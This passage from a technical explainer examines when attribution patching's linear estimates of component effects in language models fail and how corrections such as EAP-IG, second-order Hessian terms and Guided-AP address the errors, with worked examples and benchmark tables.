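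Many of the components the method missed were attention queries and keys. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, the product of a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that token's weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, flat near 0 and near 1. Suppose the weight is 0.9975 and a patch lowers the score by 12. The weight falls to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. But the curve's slope at the starting weight is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.03.

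The correction computes the attention step exactly and approximates only what comes after it. Kramár and colleagues combine the new query or key with the saved activations from the clean run to get the new attention weights, then multiply the change in these weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two runs of the model. In the example, the estimate now includes the full drop of 0.995. On a prompt about cities and countries, the correction removed most of the serious misses among the attention components.

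The method can also miss a component whose direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero.

To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When the pass blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate includes only the direct effect of 1.00. In a 24-layer model, this raises the component's score from zero to about 0.04, still below the true effect of 0.10. The extra passes helped on single pairs of prompts but mattered less when the researchers averaged over many pairs, because the cancellation tends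 to happen only on particular prompts.

With or without these corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any alternative Kramár and colleagues tried. They judged it only by how well it ranked components, so their results don't show how large its errors are. They also expect it to do worse on whole layers than on heads and neurons.

### Effects that vanish under exact patching too

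Some components appear unimportant in both the linear estimate and the patched run. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that attends equally to two tokens carrying the same information. Across three tokens, the attention weights are ½, ½ and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. If we remove the first token's score, the softmax moves that token's weight to the second token and the output stays at 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

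The gradient behaves in the same way. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, aⱼ its score, and gⱼ the rate at which the output z changes with the weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If every token with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences are zero and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

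The exact effect of changing one score is also close to zero, so this isn't a linearisation error. Integrating the gradient along the path of a single score would give the same answer. Edin and colleagues instead want to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the weights and brings in tokens with different values of g. In their tests, GIM's estimate was closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of removing the two largest scores together. They acknowledge that whether to estimate the joint effect depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes the scores always change together.

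Nanda describes the opposite case. When an important head in GPT-2 small fails, backup heads in later layers compensate, so the full patch has little effect. But the compensation is nonlinear along the path, and the gradient at the start can be large. The linear estimate is then large for a head whose removal would hardly matter. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since the head does do something that doesn't show up in the patched run.

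### Products and normalisation

Attention also multiplies quantities that depend on the same activation, which causes a linearisation error. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a query is 4X and a key is 5X, so the score is 20X². Changing X from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 180. The gradient at X = 3 is 120, so the linear estimate is a drop of 360, twice the true change. This estimate adds the effect of reducing the query with the key fixed at 15 to the effect of reducing the key with the query fixed at 12, although both fall to 0 together.

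GIM corrects this by dividing the gradient by two. Halving is exactly right when the activation goes from 3 to 0, because the gradient falls steadily from 120 to 0 and averages 60. But it works only if the activation goes to zero. If a patch changes X from 3 to 2, the exact change is 100, the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. Activation patching usually replaces one non-zero activation with another, so the correction can make the estimate worse. Edin and colleagues note that the correction also doesn't account for the possibility that a single component may feed the query much more than the key.

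Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it, explains much of the error in linear estimates for large patches. For example, suppose the residual-stream vector is (1, 0) and the output is the second entry minus the first, all divided by the vector's length. Replacing the vector with (0, 1) changes the output from −1 to 1. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 1), with a first entry of zero because stretching a vector along its own direction doesn't change its normalised value. The linear estimate of the change is therefore 1, half the exact change.

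Nanda expected linear estimates to be almost perfect for patches to the residual stream near the last layer, since little computation remains, but found that normalisation made them inaccurate. The proposed remedy is to treat the vector's length as a constant when taking the derivative. In the example this gives 2, which is exact because both vectors have length 1. If the new vector were (0, 2), the exact change would still be 2 but the estimate would be 3. Kramár and colleagues think the remedy should help for residual-stream patches, because the old and new vectors tend to have similar lengths but different directions. They did not measure how much it helps.

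GIM also holds the length constant, but for a different reason. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, and the normalisation then amplifies everything that remains. A patched run includes this amplification. GIM excludes it to measure what the component contributed before the rescaling, so its scores can differ by design from the exact patching effect.

### Averaging gradients while the whole input moves

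A single gradient fails when the model is flat around the starting point, so an obvious improvement is to average gradients along a path. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does this for edges, in a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). One motive was that some output measures, such as the KL divergence from the model's original predictions, have zero gradient at the starting point, so ordinary attribution patching gives every edge a score of zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the more general problem that a locally flat loss makes the single gradient underestimate edges that matter.

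EAP-IG moves the embeddings of the whole prompt in a straight line from the corrupted prompt x* to the clean prompt x. In the form given by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the score of the edge from component u to component v is

(u − u*) · (1/K) Σₖ ∂m/∂v, evaluated at the input x* + (k/K)(x − x*),

where m is the output measure, u and u* are the component's outputs on the two prompts, and k runs from 1 to K. Cheng and colleagues use ten points. Every point on the path provides gradients for all edges at once, so the method needs only a handful of backward passes however many edges there are.

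To get the exact effect of patching one component u, one would instead leave the rest of the run as it is, move only u in a straight line from u* to u, and average the gradient along that line. Completeness then holds for the entries of u, but every component needs a separate path.

When the whole prompt moves along the path, completeness holds for the embeddings but not generally for the components inside the model, because those components don't change linearly along the path. For example, suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, the component is u = x² and the output is m = u². The output rises by 1. The gradient of m with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages ⅔ over the path, so the EAP-IG score is ⅔. Moving u itself linearly from 0 to 1 would give an average gradient of 1, which matches the exact effect. The EAP-IG score is too low because u changes fastest near the end of the path,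 where the gradient is largest, but the method weights all points equally.

Interactions between components can also make an estimate wrong. If u₁ and u₂ both equal x and the output is their product, then patching either one alone, starting from zero, has no effect, but EAP-IG gives each a score of ½. That score is wrong as an estimate of the patching effect, but it is reasonable as a share of what the two components do together, and someone looking for a circuit would want to find both.

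Edin and colleagues compared these methods on a public benchmark for finding circuits. The benchmark keeps the edges a method scores highest, replaces the rest with their values from the other prompt, and measures the share of the model's performance that remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The first task in the table is to name the right person in sentences like Nanda's.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average of 11 tests |
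|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Single gradient (EAP) | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, moving internal activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.13 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | not run |

Averaging along a path helps a great deal. On the name task in Qwen-2.5, the single gradient did no better than random scores. But the benchmark doesn't measure how accurately a method estimates patching effects, because exact patching of each edge scored lower than both versions of EAP-IG. A circuit keeps or replaces many edges at once, so methods that account for joint changes have an advantage. Scores above 1 also mean that the circuit outperformed the full model. On a companion measure of how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance,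 GIM and EAP-IG scored about the same.

Two methods from 2025 change other parts of the procedure. EAP-GP adapts its path to avoid flat regions, and RelP replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

### Just before the output, the estimate is nearly exact

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, tested the linear approximation at the point where it is most likely to be accurate. They replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token after the last layer with the one from a second prompt. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain after that point, so the patched run gives the same output as the second prompt, and the exact effect is the difference in output between the two prompts. They covered 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In thirteen of the models, the first-order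 value averaged over the test pairs differed from the exact effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

These figures use the gradient halfway between the two activations, whereas attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz also computed the errors using the starting gradient. On test sets that contain every pair of prompts in both orders, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where both were non-zero. The midpoint error was typically about half as large as the starting-point error, with a median ratio of −0.52.

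The pattern follows from the integration rules that these estimates correspond to. Let g(t) be the output as the activation moves along the line from one prompt's value to the other's. The starting-point estimate is g′(0) for the original pair. For the reversed pair it is g′(1), because reversing the pair flips both the direction of the change and the sign of the output measure. Their average, ½(g′(0) + g′(1)), is the trapezoid rule with one step. The midpoint gradient gives g′(½) for both orders, which is the midpoint rule.

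Expanding g′ around t = ½ shows that, to leading order, the exact change is g′(½) + g‴/24 and the trapezoid estimate is g′(½) + g‴/8. The midpoint estimate, g′(½), therefore has an error of −g‴/24, and the trapezoid estimate has an error of g‴/8 − g‴/24 = g‴/12. These are the values in the paper's Proposition 9, and the midpoint error is −½ times the trapezoid error. Simpson's rule came closer to the exact effect than either estimate in all but three tasks with pairs in both orders.

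The accuracy of these averages doesn't carry over to single pairs. For g(t) = t³, the exact change is 1, but the starting-point estimate is 0 for one order and 3 for the other. Their average is 1.5, and the midpoint estimate is 0.75. The errors of the two orders partly cancel in the average because their second-derivative terms have opposite signs. Attribution patching on one pair in one direction doesn't have this cancellation.

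The exception among the fourteen models was Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits by passing each one through 30·tanh(logit/30). The answers' logits were typically around 42 before this step, where the function has flattened considerably. The midpoint estimate differed from the exact effect by a median of 6.1% with the cap and 3.3% without it, and the lower figure is in line with other models of similar size. The cap is a saturating function, like those that cause errors in attention. Removing it leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence of how one nonlinearity affects the estimate.

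Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested the estimates inside six of the smaller models by replacing the residual-stream vector at one token in one layer. The midpoint estimate was a median of 1.01 to 1.03 times the exact effect, and it was more accurate than the starting-point estimate at 79% to 86% of the locations. This is much better than Nanda's results for the residual stream would suggest. However, the midpoint gradient requires a separate run for each location, with that location's activation moved halfway to its replacement, so a single backward pass can no longer cover all components.

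The main experiments use patches that copy only the part of an activation along one direction d. If the activation changes by δ and the gradient is w, the linear estimate for such a patch is (w·d)(d·δ). With δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because the part left out has an effect of −0.21. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation even in a linear model. The largest value that any direction can reach, averaged over the pairs, can be computed from the gradients.

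Training a direction to change the model's answer tests that ceiling, since the training will use any nonlinearity that raises the effect. Just before the output, no trained direction in the thirteen models without a cap significantly exceeded it. Inside the network, trained directions exceeded it at 4,894 of 18,221 locations. Holding the later attention weights at their original values removed 85% of the directions' effect at those locations, so the linear approximation failed there mainly because the patches changed those weights.

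## Can the error be found and corrected without many steps along the path?

The second derivative at the starting activation often shows which linear estimates are wrong, and adding a second-order term corrects some of them. But this takes extra derivative computations for every component, while running the model with the component patched gives the exact effect with less compute. A correction that takes less compute is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors in their linear estimates to adjust the other estimates.

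### Adding the second-order term

The leading part of the linearisation error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the Hessian of the output M at the starting activation a. Zhang and Wang add this term to the attribution-patching estimate. For an activation with 4,096 entries, H has nearly 17 million, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Computing this Hessian-vector product takes two backward passes:

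1. Compute the gradient of M at a, keeping a record of the computation so that the software can differentiate the gradient as well.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which is a single number, and compute its gradient with respect to a. The result is Hδ.

The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ. For example, let M = a₁²a₂, with starting point (1, 1) and δ = (1, 1). The gradient is (2a₁a₂, a₁²), and its dot product with δ is 2a₁a₂ + a₁². At the starting point this equals 3, which is the linear estimate. Differentiating this dot product gives Hδ = (2a₂ + 2a₁, 2a₁), which is (4, 2) at the starting point, so δᵀHδ is 6 and the correction is 3. The corrected estimate is 6, and the exact change is 7.

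The remaining error comes from changes in H along the path. If moving the activation by a distance r changes H by at most L₃r, this error is at most L₃|δ|³/6. Halving the size of the patch therefore cuts the bound by a factor of eight, compared with four for the linear estimate.

### Which estimates need correcting?

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to predict which estimates are wrong. Their reliability score is

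|δᵀHδ| / (2|linear estimate|),

the size of the correction relative to the estimate. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the example above the score is 1, and the actual error is 4/3 of the linear estimate.

For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small detects repeated names. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but the linear estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th. The method flags this head because its score is 1.32. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the exact effect, and moves the head up to 12th.

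Zhang and Wang tested whether the score identifies estimates that are off by more than 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, meaning a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad, so a high score is weak evidence that an estimate is bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with 3% of those below the threshold, which makes a low score good evidence that an estimate is usable.

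Because the score uses the curvature at the starting point, it can miss errors that arise farther along the path. For tanh between 0 and 2, the second derivative at the start is zero, so the score is zero even though the linear estimate is about twice the exact change. The correction can also fail when the score correctly indicates an error. On the plateau function from the earlier section, the score is 10, but the corrected estimate is still only 1% of the exact change.

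The proposed workflow is to estimate every effect by attribution patching, flag the components with high scores and correct only those. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that this achieves 91% of the improvement with 26% of the computation. But the score's numerator is twice the size of the correction, so anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. The reported saving therefore seems to leave out the computation needed for scoring. Flagging saves computation only if the next step requires more of it than scoring does, as the multi-step correction does.

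### Several corrections along the path

For a large patch, the second-order term can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and makes a corrected estimate for each one:

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)],

where aₖ = a + (k/K)δ and k runs from 0 to K − 1. The gradient terms are the left-endpoint sum for the path integral, and the Hessian terms account for how the gradient changes within each step. Each step leaves an error of at most L₃(|δ|/K)³/6, so the K errors add up to at most L₃|δ|³/(6K²).

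The table compares several estimates of the change in tanh between 0.5 and 4.5, where the function levels off soon after the start.

| Estimate | Backward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 3.15 |
| One second-order correction | 2 | −2.67 |
| Five-step correction | 10 | 0.47 |
| Midpoint rule with ten steps | 10 | 0.53 |
| Exact change | none | 0.54 |

A single correction makes the estimate worse and gives it the wrong sign. Five correction steps bring it close to the exact change, but the midpoint rule is more accurate with the same number of backward passes. Both methods' errors fall as 1/K², but the midpoint rule's bound, L₃|δ|³/(24K²), is a quarter of the bound for the multi-step correction. The midpoint rule also takes one backward pass per step instead of two, so with the same number of passes its bound is one sixteenth as large. In theory, then, the path integral can be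 estimated without the Hessian, since gradients at well-chosen points give a smaller error bound with less computation.

### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were naming the right person, completing a fact, and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The output was the log probability of the correct next token. Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects.

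| Model and task | Linear estimate | One correction | Five-step correction | Integral with ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
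| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | not run |

On the name task, the five-step correction removed about 80% of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, much as in the tanh example, but using five steps fixed this.

The five-step correction and the ten-step integral take the same number of backward passes. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between them on seven of nine tasks, and a small advantage for the five-step correction on the other two. They also describe the five-step correction as more accurate than integration on Pythia-410M and as requiring less computation, but they compare it with a 35-step integral, which had an error of 18.47%. The ten-step integral had a slightly lower error than the five-step correction on that model.

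The results for the year task are harder to interpret. For GPT-2 small, the main results give errors of 23.33% for the five-step correction and 32.98% for the integral, but the paired comparison of the same two methods gives a difference of 0.16 percentage points.

More accurate estimates also helped find circuits. When applied to each edge separately, the multi-step correction scored higher than EAP-IG in five of six tests on the benchmark from the previous section. For the name task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it scored 1.76, well above exact patching of every edge, so accurate estimates of single-edge effects can't fully explain the higher score.

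### Why does an exact method leave a 41% error?

With enough steps, the integral along one head's patch should match the exact effect. But on fact completion in Gemma-2-2B, the ten-step integral still had an error of 40.57%, which Zhang and Wang do not explain.

The remaining error is unlikely to come from using too few steps. Going from one step to five should cut the bound on the error by a factor of 25, but in Gemma-2-9B the error fell only from 56.97% to 56.93%. On the name task in Pythia-410M, the integral had a larger error with 35 steps than with ten. In Gemma-2-2B, the integral and the five-step correction differ by only 0.09 points, although they sample the path differently. The most likely explanation is that both have converged to the same value, and that this value differs from the effect Zhang and Wang measured.

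The metric alone can't be the cause, because exact estimates would score zero on it. But it mostly reflects the heads with the largest effects. Across all heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median relative error fell from 7.4% to 0.8% after a single correction, so the typical head has no such problem.

One possibility is a mismatch between the two computations. For example, if the integral and the exact run replace the activation at different token positions, the integral converges to the effect of a different patch. Another possibility is rounding, because Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere, and an exact effect is often the difference between two nearly equal outputs. More steps would fix neither problem. One could check for both by running the model at each end of the integration path and comparing the difference in output with the integral and with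 the reference effect. Until someone does this, we can't tell from the results for facts how much of the linearisation error the corrections remove.

### Does the curvature come from later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, not the component itself. They compared the output's second derivative with respect to a neuron's value to the second derivative of the neuron's activation function. In three models, the two differed by a factor of 2 to 66, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%.

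For attention heads, the conclusion follows almost directly from how the patch is defined. The patch replaces the head's output, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds to the residual stream, so any curvature must arise later. Consistent with this, the median estimated rate of change of the Hessian in GPT-2 small fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

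For neurons, by contrast, the same study's measurements show that most of the error comes from the neurons' own activation functions. Patching a neuron before its activation function has the same exact effect as patching it after, provided the new values correspond. The linear estimates differ only because the estimate for patching before the function must also approximate the function itself. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%.

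The comparison of second derivatives doesn't contradict this, because it leaves out a factor. Suppose a neuron has value z and activation function φ, and the later layers multiply its output by a constant w. The second derivative of the model's output with respect to z is then wφ″(z). All of the curvature comes from the neuron, but this derivative differs from the neuron's own second derivative, φ″(z), by the factor w, which varies from neuron to neuron.

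In practice, patching neurons after the activation function is better, because the linear estimate is already good there and the second-order correction improves it by only 2% to 7%. Estimates for the features of a sparse autoencoder in GPT-2 small were even better, with a correlation of at least 0.9996 to the exact effects before any correction.

### Integrated Hessians and the missing half

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a method called Integrated Hessians to measure how input coordinates interact. In the sentence "this movie was not bad", for example, it can detect that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". A coordinate's share under integrated gradients is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time. For two different coordinates i and j, this gives

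Γᵢⱼ = δᵢδⱼ ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(a + αβδ) dα dβ.

Zhang and Wang compared this method with their own correction and found that it corrects too little of the error. If the Hessian is constant, only the weight αβ varies, and its average is ¼. Summed over all pairs of coordinates, the Hessian terms come to ¼δᵀHδ, half the correction required for the linear estimate. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the method left an error of 10.15%, compared with 2.97% for the five-step correction with the same amount of computation. It did better than a single second-order correction on that task and avoided the overshoot in Pythia-410M, probably because it averages the curvature over the path and makes a smaller correction.

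The complete method doesn't have this shortfall. When i = j, the formula adds a first-derivative term, δᵢ ∫∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(a + αβδ) dα dβ. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the Hessian term and this additional term are each ½, so they sum to the exact change of 1. Janizek and colleagues prove that the terms always add up to the exact change. The shortfall arises from using only the Hessian terms to correct a linear estimate, which isn't what they designed the method for.

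The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so every Hessian-based correction is zero too. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, without retraining the network. The result describes a slightly different network from the original.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

Measuring a component's effect exactly also gives the error of its linear estimate. If other components have similar errors, one can use this error to correct their estimates without measuring them exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) builds a method called Guided-AP on this idea. It relies on two regularities. The errors of many components often have the same sign on a single prompt, and a component tends to have a similar error across prompts for the same task.

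For a single prompt and one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, the method works as follows:

1. Compute attribution-patching estimates for all neurons.
2. Sort the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates, pick eight at random from each group, and measure these 64 exactly.
3. Subtract each of the 64 estimates from its exact effect, and add the median of these differences to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
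4. Measure another 192 neurons exactly, choosing those with the largest estimates.

The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, their median is 0.03, which is close to the error for most neurons. Their mean is 0.204, and correcting by that amount would make most estimates worse.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same runtime on exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17% for names, 26% for facts and 20% for subject–verb agreement. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the error by 14% to 18%, with exact measurements of only 1% of each layer's neurons. However, the errors were already small. In one comparison on facts, the total error fell from 1.7% to 1.2% of the total effect.

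The shift helps if the errors have the same sign and similar sizes, and if the improvement outweighs the loss from measuring fewer of the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in 43% to 51% of the cases tested, depending on the task. The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for names in Gemma-2-9B.

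The shared error seems to be mostly a real effect of linearisation. Rounding could also produce a shared error, because every exact effect on a prompt is calculated by subtracting the same baseline output. But when Zhang and colleagues computed the final step in double precision, for both the measurements and the reference effects, Guided-AP still lowered the error by 16% for names and 25% for facts.

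For averages over many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. In two Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts. They then added each measured head's mean error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts. On fact completion, the error of the averages fell by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had a correction, so a small number of them must account for most of the error.

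The same procedure raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52% on names. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang and colleagues measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate ranked high, so the head's mean error on those prompts could differ from its overall mean error. Where the correction helped, it took a projected 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the initial measurements. For analyses of 100 prompts, exact measurements of the largest estimates were always better.

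### Exact patching is often cheaper than correcting an estimate

Attribution patching covers every component in one backward pass, but the second-order correction can't. Computing Hδ for all components at once includes each component's interactions with all the others, as if they had been patched together. Isolating a component's own curvature takes a separate Hessian-vector product, with one forward and two backward passes, but patching that component exactly takes a single forward pass, as Nanda notes.

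Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average time per layer on fact completion and the remaining error as a share of the total effect. The three derivative-based corrections cover only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.28 | 1.83% |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 1.73% |
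| Guided-AP | 1.30 | 1.23% |
| One second-order correction | 18.70 | 1.76% |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 53.43 | 0% |
| Integral with eight points | 146.56 | 1.76% |
| Five-step correction | 169.15 | 1.76% |

Exactly patching every neuron in the layer took less than a third as long as applying the five-step correction to 256 of them. Part of this gap comes from the implementation. In Qwen3-8B, the exact patches ran in batches of 16 while the Hessian-vector products ran one at a time, and one product took as long as about 15 exact patches.

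Zhang and Wang call per-head integration infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more, because ten steps would take about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single correction. But exact patching needs a tenth as many runs as the ten-step integral and no backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, exact patching would take about 20 GPU-hours per task, which is within the range for a single correction. Exact patching is clearly feasible at this scale, since Zhang and Wang measure the errors they report for Llama-3.1-8B against exact effects.

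Random probes can estimate the curvature of all components at once. Each probe multiplies the Hessian by a vector of random signs, then multiplies each entry of the result by the matching random sign. The interactions between components cancel on average, but they add a lot of noise to any single probe. For the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that this noise was typically 77 times as large as the curvature. The noise falls with the square root of the number of probes, so reducing it to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 probes on one prompt, five times the number of exact patches needed for all the heads. The probes are more useful when averaged over prompts. Eight probes on each of 50 prompts lowered the error of the average effects on facts by 46%.

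The option that takes the least compute depends on the accuracy required. For an error of at most 1% in Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP was about eight times faster on names than exact patching of the largest estimates. On subject–verb agreement, exact patching of 32 neurons was enough and took a third as long as Guided-AP. On facts, Guided-AP with 256 measurements missed the target, and exact patching needed 5,664 measurements to reach it.

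## What does a matrix that reproduces one output exactly say about other inputs?

If a matrix reproduces one output exactly, we can't infer anything about other inputs from that match alone. For any non-zero input x, many matrices A satisfy Ax = f(x), and they can give different results for a different input. What the matrix can predict depends on how it was built. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the Jacobian reproduces the output, and because it is the derivative, it also predicts the effect of small changes to the input. In a language model, the matrix that reproduces the output leaves out part of the derivative, so it can get the effect of even tiny changes wrong.

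### ReLU networks without bias terms

If we remove the biases (the constant vectors that the layers add) from a ReLU network, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every neuron's value by α and leaves the same neurons on. Hence

f(αx) = αf(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives J(x)x = f(x). Differentiating with respect to x gives J(αx) = J(x), so the Jacobian is constant along the ray from zero through x.

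At (2, 1), the Jacobian of the small network from the first section has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 4), and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives the network's output, (5, 8). The same matrix is exact at (20, 10), where the output is (50, 80). At (2, 4) it gives (2, 20), but the true output is (6, 18), because h₂ is off there. Because the network has no biases, its linear regions are wedges that spread out from zero. The Jacobian therefore stays exact at any distance along the ray from zero through (2, 1), but may be wrong after a small move off that ray.

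The gradient is constant on the line from zero to x, so its average there equals the gradient at x, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals the gradient times the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general result. If f(αx) = αᵏf(x), the share of coordinate i is xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ divided by k. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), k is 2 and xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ is 1 for both coordinates, so each share is ½, as on the straight line in the earlier table. Hesse and colleagues use this result to compute the shares from one gradient instead of dozens or hundreds, and report that removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly in the two applications they tested.

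Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes using bias-free networks to find which genes determine a cell's position on a map of cells. For these networks, the Jacobian and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same contributions, so the paper is wrong to contrast the Jacobian's exact contributions with approximate ones from methods such as integrated gradients.

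### What denoising networks gain from removing biases

The identity f(x) = J(x)x has been most useful for networks that remove noise from images. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) removed the biases from several such networks. The original networks did badly on noise levels outside their training range, but the bias-free versions worked well at a noise standard deviation of 90 after training only on values up to 10.

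Each row of the Jacobian then gives one pixel of the clean image as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights average over uniform areas without crossing edges and spread over a wider area as the noise increases. Most of the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on different patterns in the image, were close to zero, so the network discards most of the noisy input.

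*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) analyses the Jacobian's eigenvectors, treating the Jacobian as symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks. The network then splits the noisy image into components along the eigenvectors and multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is near zero, adding a small amount of its eigenvector to the image also barely changes the output. This conclusion about other inputs is justified because the matrix is the derivative of the network. Researchers still build denoisers this way, for example in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026).

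### With biases, the Jacobian predicts changes but doesn't rebuild the output

A ReLU network with biases equals Wx + b within each linear region, where W is the Jacobian and b is the combined effect of all the biases. In *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how well image classifiers perform when only Wx or only b determines the answer.

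| Network and dataset | Full network | Wx alone | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300, handwritten digits | 98.2% | 97.9% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 18.2% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

In the two larger networks, b alone gets most of the answers right. This is possible because b depends on which neurons are on, so it carries information about the image to the output. The product of the Jacobian and the image is a poor guide to these networks' answers, but the Jacobian still exactly predicts the effect of any change to the image that stays within the linear region. A matrix can therefore reproduce an output without predicting how it changes, and vice versa.

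### The detached Jacobian of a language model

Many recent language models have no biases in their linear layers, but their Jacobians still don't reproduce their outputs. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a different matrix that does. The construction writes each nonlinear operation as A(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself:

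- For normalisation, A(x) is one over the vector's size.
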